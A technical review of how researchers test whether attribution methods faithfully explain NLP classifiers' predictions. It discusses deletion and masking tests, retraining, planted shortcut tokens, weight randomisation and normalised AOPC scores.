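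The test can still work when the deletion leaves nonsense. In another example, the question is where the Broncos practised, and the paragraph names the practice grounds of two teams. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence doesn't change. The test correctly shows that the model didn't depend on the team's name, so an explanation that highlighted "Broncos" would have been plausible but unfaithful.

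When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction in 81.3% of cases, so the remnants aren't just accidents of a single network. Both models had probably learned that certain words go with certain labels.

Input reduction mainly undermines tests that delete the lowest-ranked words first. A probability that stays high after most of a text is deleted doesn't show that the remaining words contain the evidence a reader would look for, or that the deleted words played no part in the original prediction.

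Heavy masking can also distort a test that removes the highest-ranked words. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, trained BERT to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture, and tested it on 48 other transcripts. They used integrated gradients to find the tokens that counted towards a dementia prediction, and masked them starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of dementia fell less when they masked more tokens. The average fall was 0.026 with 5% of the tokens masked, 0.014 with 20%, and 0.007 with 50%. The scores may have been poor, but Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also warn that heavy masking may affect the results by making the inputs unfamiliar to the model.

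### Deleting, masking or replacing

The damage depends partly on what takes the deleted word's place. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five options. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a BERT variant trained differently, ten times each on SST-2 and on SNLI, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They removed the same tokens under every option, so they took differences in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar each option's inputs were to the model.

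| Option | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A special symbol in each gap | One of the two best |
| Attention mask | The full text, but no position can attend to the removed tokens | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text, with later tokens moved forward | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | An embedding of zeros in each gap | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
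| Sampled replacements | Words that a language model considers likely in each gap | Often more than 10 points below the best option |

The mask token probably does well because it appeared in both models' pre-training, whereas a zero vector corresponds to no token. Jiang and colleagues deleted tokens, so part of their probability drops may come from the shortened text. That part is probably smaller when 11% of a long review is deleted than when up to 80% of the tokens are missing from the short sentences of SST-2.

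Sampled replacements did surprisingly poorly, given that they produce the most natural texts, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. For the other four options, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. Sampling was too slow for that, so they used one set. With ten versions, the others can outvote one that happened to lose the decisive word, so some of the gap may come from the voting.

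Sampled replacements also have a problem of their own, because they add new evidence. If "wonderful" disappears from "the acting is wonderful", the language model may suggest "terrible". Averaging over many suggestions avoids dependence on any one of them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build a score on this idea. For a word in a text x and an output y, it is

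score = ln [ p(y | x) / Σ p(w | rest of x) × p(y | x with w in that place) ], summed over all words w

The denominator is the probability of the output when the word is unknown, instead of missing. Suppose only three words fit after "the acting is":

| Word | Probability in this gap | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| terrible | 0.2 | 0.05 |

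The average probability of "positive" is 0.755, so the score of "wonderful" is ln(0.95/0.755), or 0.23. The method never leaves a gap in the input, but it still has the redundancy problem, because a word that readers could guess from its context gets a low score. If the rest of the review made "wonderful" the only possible word, the average would be 0.95 and the score zero, even if the model relied on that word alone.

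### What the model never learned

Hase and colleagues disagree with a common way of stating the objection to unfamiliar inputs, that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar text caused the fall in probability. They argue that, for one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change in output. How the model would have responded if such texts had been familiar is a question about a different model.

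Their own objection is that people expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's output also depends on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with the mask token turns every input into the same lone mask token, which never occurred in the dictionary. Suppose the model gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.95 and happens to give the mask token 0.5, a drop of 0.45. A second model, trained from a different random start, might give "wonderful" the same 0.95 but the mask token 0.9, a drop of only 0.05. Both models learned the same thing about "wonderful", and the drops differ only because the models give the mask token different probabilities.

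### Retraining on the reduced texts

One solution is to train a model on the reduced texts so that they are familiar to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-scored pixels in every image with an uninformative value such as grey, trained a new model on these images, and compared its accuracy with that of a model trained on images with random pixels removed. The new model has seen such gaps in training, so lower accuracy means that the missing pixels contained information about the label that the rest of the image couldn't replace.

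Redundancy makes the opposite result hard to read. If accuracy stays high, the scores may be wrong, or other parts of the input may contain the same information. Madsen and colleagues therefore developed a recursive version for text:

1. Fine-tune a model and score the tokens of every text.
2. Replace the top 10% with the mask token.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the masked texts.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, and mask another 10%.
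5. Continue until all the tokens are masked, and compare the accuracy at each level with that for random masking.

Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, and ordinary ROAR did worse, on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative and redundant with one another.

To summarise the results, they measure the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the method's ranking. They express it as a percentage of the largest area expected, which a method would reach if its first deletions lowered performance to the level of a fully masked text. Zero means no better than random. For RoBERTa-base, averaged over five training runs, the scores on sentiment data were:

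| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 26.1% | 25.4% |
| Gradient times input | 18.6% | 16.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9% | 35.1% |

Removing the tokens chosen by any of the three methods hurt performance more than removing random tokens, even though the models had been able to adapt to the gaps. This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs don't cause all the damage in ordinary deletion tests. But the ranking of the methods didn't carry over to other tasks. Integrated gradients did worst of the three on artificial question-answering tasks.

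Retraining introduces a new problem, because the choice of masked words can reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues compute the scores for the correct label, so the label affects which words are masked. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, the retrained model can learn that "bad" means "positive", and accuracy then rises as more words are masked. They argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

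The most serious counter-objection is that the retrained model is a different model. Suppose a classifier relies on "wonderful" and not on "superb", although both predict the label equally well. If "wonderful" is masked throughout the data, a new model can learn to use "superb" and lose hardly any accuracy. That small loss would show that the reviews contain other words that predict the label, but the original classifier might still have performed badly without "wonderful". The recursive version does then find "superb", but only by explaining the new model.

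Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure evaluates an architecture rather than a particular model. It also evaluates a method's scores over a whole dataset, so it can't test the explanation of a single review.

### Fine-tuning with random gaps

A model fine-tuned on texts with missing tokens doesn't need retraining for each deletion test. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to the fine-tuning data, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and from 92.9% to 92.4% on SST-2. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points (for BERT on SNLI), and the differences between ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

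This training makes the probability on a shortened text easier to interpret. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's output for a set of remaining words equals the share of positive reviews among the training texts that leave those words after deletion. If "but the is" comes equally often from positive and negative reviews, the best output is 0.5. A well-trained model's probability therefore estimates how likely the review is to be positive given the remaining words, and the drop measures how much the deleted words raised that estimate.

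The change in training also affected the size of the drops. For the 500 shortest test sentences of SST-2, Hase and colleagues could try every possible set of words and find the best scores that any method could reach:

| | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average drop from deleting words | 0.563 | 0.493 |
| Smallest average drop from keeping only a few words | −0.009 | 0.027 |

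The negative number means that ordinary BERT was slightly more confident about the best fragments than about the full sentences, much like the models that Feng and colleagues studied. After training with gaps, it was slightly less confident about the fragments than about the full sentences. The largest drop from deleting words shrank by about an eighth. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the largest drop found by a random search shrank far more, from 0.558 to 0.316.

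Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliar inputs, since a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme on kinds of text it was never trained on. But training with gaps may also teach BERT to use more of the words in a sentence, because any one of them may be missing. Deleting a few words would then lower the probability less for a reason unrelated to the strangeness of the text, so the difference may overstate how much of the original drop came from unfamiliar inputs.

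In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) use a similar approach with the mask token. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on full texts, on average over 16 datasets. With every token masked, they did about as well as always predicting the most common class, while ordinary models did worse.

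Madsen and colleagues also tested directly whether masked texts had become familiar to the model. They recorded its internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then calculated how unusual the activations were by comparison when an attribution method chose the masks. Only the models trained with masks passed the test consistently. They point out that a pass isn't proof, because a statistical test can fail to detect a difference.

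With this model they could repeat the recursive masking without any retraining. The results on SST-2 can be compared with the retraining results for three methods, if one ignores the signs of the scores:

| Method | With retraining | With masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| Gradient times input, without signs | 18.6% | 23.5% |
| Integrated gradients, without signs | 32.9% | 45.3% |

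The order is the same in both columns, so it is less likely to be an accident of either procedure. The higher numbers in the second column are harder to interpret because the models differ and retraining can leak the label.

Keeping the signs of the scores makes a large difference. With signs, integrated gradients reached 105.6% and leave-one-out reached 171.3%. A method can exceed 100% because removing only the words that support the correct label can leave words that support the opposite one, which lowers accuracy below the level for a fully masked text. Gradient times input got −12.2% with signs, so masking its top tokens did less damage than masking random ones. Because the model was trained on texts with masked tokens, this failure is better evidence against the method than a failure on unfamiliar texts would be.

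Fine-tuning a classifier with masked words answers the objection to retraining only if people do it before they put the classifier into use, so that the model they test is the model they use. Fine-tuning an existing classifier this way produces a different model, which Madsen and colleagues list as a limitation. For the same reason, nobody can check the scores for Jiang and colleagues' BERT models by fine-tuning those models again with masks.

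### What a large drop can still establish

Random deletion is the best available control for an ordinary classifier. On IMDB, deleting IBA's top tokens lowered the probability about 20 times as much as deleting the same number of random ones. Both deletions leave broken sentences of the same length, so the breakage alone doesn't explain the drop.

Subtracting one drop from the other would still not isolate the effect of the missing words. Suppose that, in the review with six words of praise, broken grammar always reduces the logit gap by 1. If random deletion spares the praise, the gap falls from 6 to 5, which lowers the probability by 0.004. If the test has removed four words of praise, the gap is already down to 2, and the same grammatical damage lowers the probability by another 0.150. Random deletion makes the damage look negligible because the probability is still close to 1. Comparing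 changes in the logit gap would avoid this problem.

Random tokens also include many words like "the", and deleting these may disturb a model less than deleting nouns or adjectives. A stricter control would delete low-scoring words of the same type and frequency as the high-scoring ones. It would also help to repeat the test by replacing words with the mask token or blocking attention to them, because each method disturbs the model differently. If the drop persists in all of these checks, it is strong evidence that the prediction depended on the deleted words as a group.

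A fall in probability doesn't show how much each deleted word contributed, or whether the words acted alone or in combination. The absence of a fall is much weaker evidence that the model ignored the deleted words than a fall is that it used them, because the remaining words may be enough to support the same prediction.

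## How can one tell which method's scores are better?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on a BERT classifier's prediction for one film-review sentence. The name "Eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from gradient length, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middle score from integrated gradients. A deletion test can rank the four methods, but a fall in probability when words are deleted has several possible causes, so it helps to begin with cases where the right answer is already known.

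### Planting the answer in the data

Bastings and colleagues create such cases by planting a shortcut, a token or pair of tokens that decides the label whatever the rest of the text says:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random places, and label each copy by the shortcut's rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
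3. Fine-tune one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model relies on the planted tokens.
5. Score the tokens of new texts that contain the shortcut, and see whether the planted ones come out on top.

They used three rules. In the simplest, "#0" indicates one class and "#1" the other. In the second, these tokens count only if another special token is also present. In the third, both tokens are present and whichever comes first decides the label. For the two-token rules, they also added one of the tokens to some original texts without changing the label, so that it did not indicate the label on its own.

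The test depends on step 4, which checks that the models use the shortcut. On new texts with the shortcut, the BERT models trained on it were right at least 99.7% of the time, while the models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Nothing else in these texts predicts the label, so the models trained on the shortcut must be using the planted tokens.

The table shows each method's precision on IMDB reviews, which is the share of planted tokens that the method ranks at the top (first place if one token was planted, the first two places if two were).

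| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
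| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On BERT, the plain length of the gradient did best, with a precision of at least 0.87 for every rule on all three datasets (the other two were SST-2 and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). On the LSTM, it found only about half of the planted tokens under the two-token rules. Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM, but its precision never exceeded 0.59 on BERT. So a method that works on one architecture may fail on another.

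Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That can't be the full explanation, because gradient times input uses the same gradients and performs badly. The zero baseline may be the problem. On BERT, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input. Using the mask token as the baseline instead raised integrated gradients' precision from 0.59 to 0.99 for the single token.

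The results also help show whether the small computing budgets that Jiang and colleagues used for the methods they compared with IBA matter. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly changed integrated gradients' results in most settings, so its baseline probably matters more than its number of steps, although no test here used as few as ten. LIME was more sensitive to the number of copies. With 100 copies it usually found a single decisive token even in a long review, but its precision for the ordered pair was 0.44, compared with 0.70 with 1,000 copies. Ordinary reviews are probably more like the ordered pair, because their evidence is spread over many words.

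In masking tests on sentiment data, Madsen and colleagues had found the opposite order for two of these methods, with integrated gradients beating the length of the gradient. Both results can be right. A gradient's length measures how sensitive the output is to a token, and in the planted texts the decisive tokens are also the ones that would flip the label if swapped. In an ordinary review, this length doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. The planted test shows which methods can expose a simple shortcut, which is a narrower task than finding the words that led to an ordinary verdict.

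Bastings and colleagues trained one model per setting and did not include IBA, but their modified datasets and models are public, so IBA could be tested on them. Because of token mixing, a bottleneck at layer 9 might give "#0" a low score even though it determines the label. Running IBA at all twelve layers on planted data would show how large this problem is.

### Randomising the model's weights

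Another check needs no special training data. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and recomputing the attribution scores at each stage. This removes what the network learned, so scores that describe the network should change.

Schulz and colleagues ran this check on 200 photographs. They compared the maps from before and after randomisation using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look that equals 1 for identical images. Randomising only the final layer lowered the average SSIM by around 0.4 for IBA, and by more for integrated gradients and for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation (the modified backpropagation in Guided Grad-CAM) stayed similar even when a large part of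 the network was random.

Guided backpropagation nevertheless did well in the same study's deletion test. On ResNet-50 with 8 × 8 tiles it scored 0.491, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.401. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and the object in a photograph usually has many. Its map can therefore cover the pixels the network relies on while hardly depending on the network's weights, so a good deletion score cannot replace the randomisation check.

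Passing the check proves little by itself, since random scores would also change every time. The check is most useful for catching particular faults. For example, if β is so low that IBA's mask stays open, a token's score depends only on how unusual its hidden vector is. Randomising the layers above the bottleneck would then barely change the ranking, and failing the check would show that the scores had nothing to do with the prediction.

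### Each model has its own scale

Once a method has passed such checks, its deletion score still needs something to compare it with. Edin and colleagues show with four very small models why an AOPC of, say, 0.70 means little without knowing the model. Each model takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and all four are present in the input. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of deletion can reach:

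| Output of the model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The top two models are linear, so the true contribution of each feature is its coefficient. For the first model, a perfect ranking is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃, and deleting the features in that order produces drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.75. For the second model, a perfect ranking produces drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.90. The scores are equally faithful in both cases, but the second model gets a higher AOPC because it relies mostly on one feature.

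The other two models differ in how features interact. With "or", one feature can substitute for another, such as "superb" for "wonderful", so deleting the first one changes nothing. With "and", deleting the first one removes their joint effect.

The remedy is to place each score between the limits for that model and text:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The equation in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, which must be the intended version.) A perfect ranking now gets 1 for every model. An AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first model and 0.64 for the second.

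Finding the limits is hard because even a text of 12 words has about 479 million possible orders of deletion. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one deletion at a time and keeps only the B most extreme ones at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model for N tokens. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a data-centre graphics card, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. Models trained on AG News needed B = 1,000 before the limits stopped changing, possibly because some words in those texts matter only when several of them are deleted together.

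The highest possible AOPC differs as much between real models as between the small ones. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using twelve models and eight attribution methods. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

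| Dataset | Order of models, top tokens deleted first | Order of models, bottom tokens first | Order of methods, top tokens first | Order of methods, bottom tokens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of all pairs of models swapped order. Comparisons between methods on a single model were much more stable, particularly on IMDB. The order of methods can still change a little because the limits also vary from text to text. Normalising therefore gives some texts more weight in the average.

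Jiang and colleagues compared their four rankings on the same BERT model for each dataset, so this problem barely affects their result on film reviews. It does affect comparisons between their figures and those from another study's BERT, since even two copies of one architecture trained from different random starts can have different limits. Edin and colleagues count eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC across models without normalising.

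Scores still differed between models after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX, reached 0.75 for a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB but 0.44 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that most methods share, such as that features are independent, but they haven't tested this.

### From the top or from the bottom

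Normalisation puts scores on a common scale, but deletion tests still favour methods that give high ranks to words whose removal changes the output most. Suppose that cutting "but" from the example review happens to lower BERT's probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.30, although "but" is no evidence of praise. A method would then do better by ranking "but" first in a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens first. Schulz and colleagues take this objection from earlier work by Ancona and colleagues. Neural networks are sensitive to small changes in the input, so the parts that disrupt the output fastest need not contain meaningful information.

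Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first penalizes a method that reserves its top places for disruptive tokens. Such a method has to rank "wonderful" lower, so the test deletes "wonderful" while much of the review is still there, and the probability falls early. To do well in both deletion orders, a method's top-ranked tokens must together be necessary for the model's prediction and nearly sufficient for it.

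The order of deletion can reverse a method's ranking. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on image transformers. Integrated gradients ranked first on all three measures that deleted the most important pixels first, and last on the one that started with the least important.

They also found that random scores did about as well as several advanced methods on such tests, and sometimes better. One photograph of a linnet, a small bird, shows why. Once 30% of the pixels had been deleted, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 whichever of three maps, one of them random, was used to choose the pixels. All the later deletions added the same large drop to each method's average. This is a reason to look at light deletion separately. With 11% of the words deleted on IMDB, Jiang and colleagues' random deletions were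 still far behind IBA's, whereas an average that runs up to 90% includes many texts with little left.

Wu and colleagues propose to delete groups of pixels one at a time instead of cumulatively:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
2. Delete each group from the intact image and record the drop in probability.
3. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their total scores. Count it as positive if the higher-scored group caused at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise.
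4. Add up the results and divide by the sum of all the differences, ignoring signs.

If three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the differences between their scores count as +2, +4 and −2. The last is negative because the group with the lower score caused the larger drop. The differences add up to 4, and dividing by the sum of their absolute values, 8, gives a result of 0.5. Random scores give an average result of zero. On ImageNet photographs, the method of Chefer and colleagues reached 0.39, AttCAT 0.36, attention rollout 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.16.

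The measure separates random scores from informative ones, but like leave-one-out, it misses evidence when another group duplicates it. The ranking of methods also depends on the number of groups. With twenty groups instead of ten, Chefer and colleagues' method fell to 0.29 while AttCAT stayed at 0.36, which reversed their order.

### Removing words at random, in proportion to their scores

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Two methods that rank "wonderful" first get the same result even if one gives it 90% of the total score and the other 10%. Soft perturbation is meant to use the values themselves. It scales each score to a value sᵢ between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. In one version, each token keeps its embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. In the other, sᵢ is the probability that the token's embedding is replaced with zeros.

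Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe two measures of this kind, which they credit to Zhao and Shan (2024):

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D is the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities on the full text and on an altered version. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The altered version is all zeros for D₀, keeps the high-scored tokens for D_keep, and removes them for D_remove. Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, but here a higher value is better for both.

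Huang and Chan point out that a method can improve its results just by giving larger scores. Larger scores keep more words in the first version, so its output stays closer to the original, and remove more words from the second, so its output moves further away. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. The random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, the second highest of the eight sets of scores tested, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

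The corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, make every method keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise all the scores of a text to a power α, chosen so that

1/n × Σ sᵢ^α = π, summed over all n tokens

For example, suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but the first method keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 1.07. With π = 0.5, the first method's scores don't change (α = 1), while the second method's need α = 0.5, the square root, which turns them into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The two methods then get identical results. For π-Soft-NC, the same transformed scores fix the expected share of tokens removed instead of kept.

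Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the curve. They tested a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets. After the correction, random scores came last on average for π-Soft-NS with both models, as they should. On π-Soft-NC, random scores still beat at least two of the eight real methods with each model. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. This could be because the models need a lot of context for these tasks or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

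Soft perturbation doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. It varies the probability of removing each token, but in any single run a token is either left intact or replaced by zeros. Hase and colleagues had found that zero vectors were one of the more damaging ways to remove a word from BERT's input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

An ordinary deletion test doesn't have the bias they corrected, because it removes the same number of tokens for every method. Applying soft perturbation to IBA would also require converting its scores from nats into probabilities. Dividing the scores by the largest one gives different probabilities than rescaling them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and raising the results to a power doesn't make them equal.

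### Methods tuned on the test that judges them

All these comparisons assume that each method's settings were chosen with equal care, but a method's inventors usually know its settings best and have the most reason to improve them. IBA had this advantage twice. Schulz and colleagues used their deletion test to choose its settings for images, trying six learning rates and seven values of β, among other settings. Jiang and colleagues also used a deletion test to choose its layer for BERT.

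The planted-word results suggest how much such choices can matter. On BERT, the precision of integrated gradients for a single planted token in IMDB reviews ranged from 0.21, with the padding token as the baseline and probabilities as the output, to 0.99, with the mask token and logits. A competing method left at default settings that happen to suit it badly can therefore look much worse than it would after a short search for better ones.

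One safeguard is to judge a method on a test that wasn't used to choose its settings. Schulz and colleagues also used Sensitivity-n, which masks random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of the pixels' scores with the fall in the class's logit. IBA did best on both networks when the test masked more than about 2,000 pixels. This supports their main result, though Sensitivity-n shares some of the deletion test's faults because it also masks parts of the image.

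Occlusion is an extreme case of a method that matches the test used to evaluate it. It scores each tile by how much the output drops when only that tile is removed. When Sensitivity-n masks very few tiles of the same size, occlusion does perfectly because the test repeats the calculation behind its scores. But on the cumulative deletion test with ResNet-50, occlusion scored only 0.162, against 0.572 for IBA.

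Contrast-CAT goes further than tuning, because a deletion test is part of the method. Of the 30 sets of scores for a text, Han and colleagues keep only those whose average drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean. Over their four sentiment datasets, the area under the curve of probability drops was as follows:

| Version | Average area |
|---|---|
| TIS, the next best method | 0.534 |
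| Contrast-CAT without the filter | 0.556 |
| Filter at one standard deviation below the mean | 0.577 |
| Filter at the mean | 0.639 |
| Filter at one standard deviation above the mean | 0.696 |

Contrast-CAT leads TIS by 0.022 without the filter and by 0.162 with it. More than four fifths of the larger lead therefore comes from the filter, which selects scores using the same kind of test that is later used to evaluate them.

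The filter uses only the model and the text, which are both available whenever someone wants an explanation, so it isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. If faithfulness meant a large drop, searching for large drops would be right, and nobody would need gradients or references, because the beam search that Edin and colleagues use to find the limits would already produce an almost perfect ranking. But if the drop is only an imperfect sign of faithfulness, a search will also find tokens whose removal disrupts the model even though they don't inform its prediction.

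The reverse test, which deletes the lowest-ranked tokens first, is better evidence for Contrast-CAT because the filter never uses that order. Contrast-CAT still did best on this test on all four datasets. On SST-2, for example, it scored 0.147 against 0.205 for AttCAT (lower is better). Han and colleagues don't report this test without the filter, so it is unclear how much subtracting references contributes. Giving AttCAT or TIS a similar choice among 30 versions of their scores would help to answer that.

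Their comparison omits IBA, and the figures from Jiang and colleagues can't be used to add it, because the two studies summarise the drops differently and use different BERT models, whose limits may differ. A direct comparison would take little computing time, since IBA, at 1.4 seconds per review, could score the 2,000 IMDB reviews of the Contrast-CAT study in about 47 minutes. Each method should get the same number of trial settings on a separate set of reviews, and the final test should be run once, in both directions, on a single model.

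### Agreement with human highlights

Some researchers compare the scores with words that people have marked, instead of deleting words. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) introduces ExpNet, a small network that learns to predict whether a person would highlight a token. Its inputs are 24 numbers per token from BERT's last layer: how much [CLS] attends to the token in each of the 12 heads, and how much the token attends to [CLS] in each head.

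Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). People had marked the words in HateXplain, but for the other two training sets a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the marking, and two people annotated the test sentences. The table shows F1 for agreement with the human highlights:

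| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Best of the other twelve methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet agrees best with people on all three tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained on. On CoLA, random highlighting agreed with people more than all twelve of the other methods did, including integrated gradients and LIME. BERT and the annotators may rely on different words to judge grammar, which is a simpler explanation than all twelve methods being worse than random at identifying the words BERT uses.

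Mihaila argues that plausibility, or agreement with human highlights, is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, because deletion creates unfamiliar inputs, redundant words mask one another's effects, and no true scores exist to check against. Deletion tests do have these faults, but that doesn't make human highlights evidence of how the model works. If a classifier has learned to rely on the planted token "#0", a method that imitates people would still mark "wonderful" and get a high F1, without showing the developer that the classifier relies on "#0".

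Half of ExpNet's 24 numbers describe what ordinary tokens attend to in the last layer. This attention can't influence the prediction, because the classifier reads only [CLS]. Yet when Mihaila used only that half, F1 on HateXplain was 0.503, higher than for the other half (0.484) or for all 24 numbers together (0.473). These attention weights may well reflect something about the words that people also notice, even though they don't affect the classifier's decision.

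People also disagree with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.84 on SST-2 but only 0.46 on HateXplain. Mihaila accepts that ExpNet's output reflects how annotators reason and isn't ground truth. ExpNet could still save annotators time or help a reader skim a long review, since neither use depends on how BERT made its prediction.

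## Do the methods work on models that generate text?

A generative model such as Llama has no classifier trained on film reviews, so Huang and Chan instruct it to reply with the single word "Positive" or "Negative" and then give it the review. The attribution methods explain the probability of the reply's first token.

### From [CLS] to the next token

The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from one hidden vector, the last layer's output at the prompt's last token. This vector serves the same purpose as the [CLS] vector in BERT.

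A generative model's probability for "Negative" is harder to interpret than BERT's. With two classes, any probability that "negative" loses goes to "positive", but in a generative model it can also go to "Neutral", "I" or any other token. If a deletion garbles the request, the probability of "Negative" may fall even though the rest of the review is as hostile as before. Measuring the difference between the logits of "Negative" and "Positive" would largely avoid this problem.

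Each position in a text-generating model also attends only to itself and earlier positions. In "not bad", the vector at "not" can't contain anything about "bad", so the model can combine the two words only at "bad" or later. A method that scores positions inside the network may therefore give the last word of a phrase the credit for the whole phrase.

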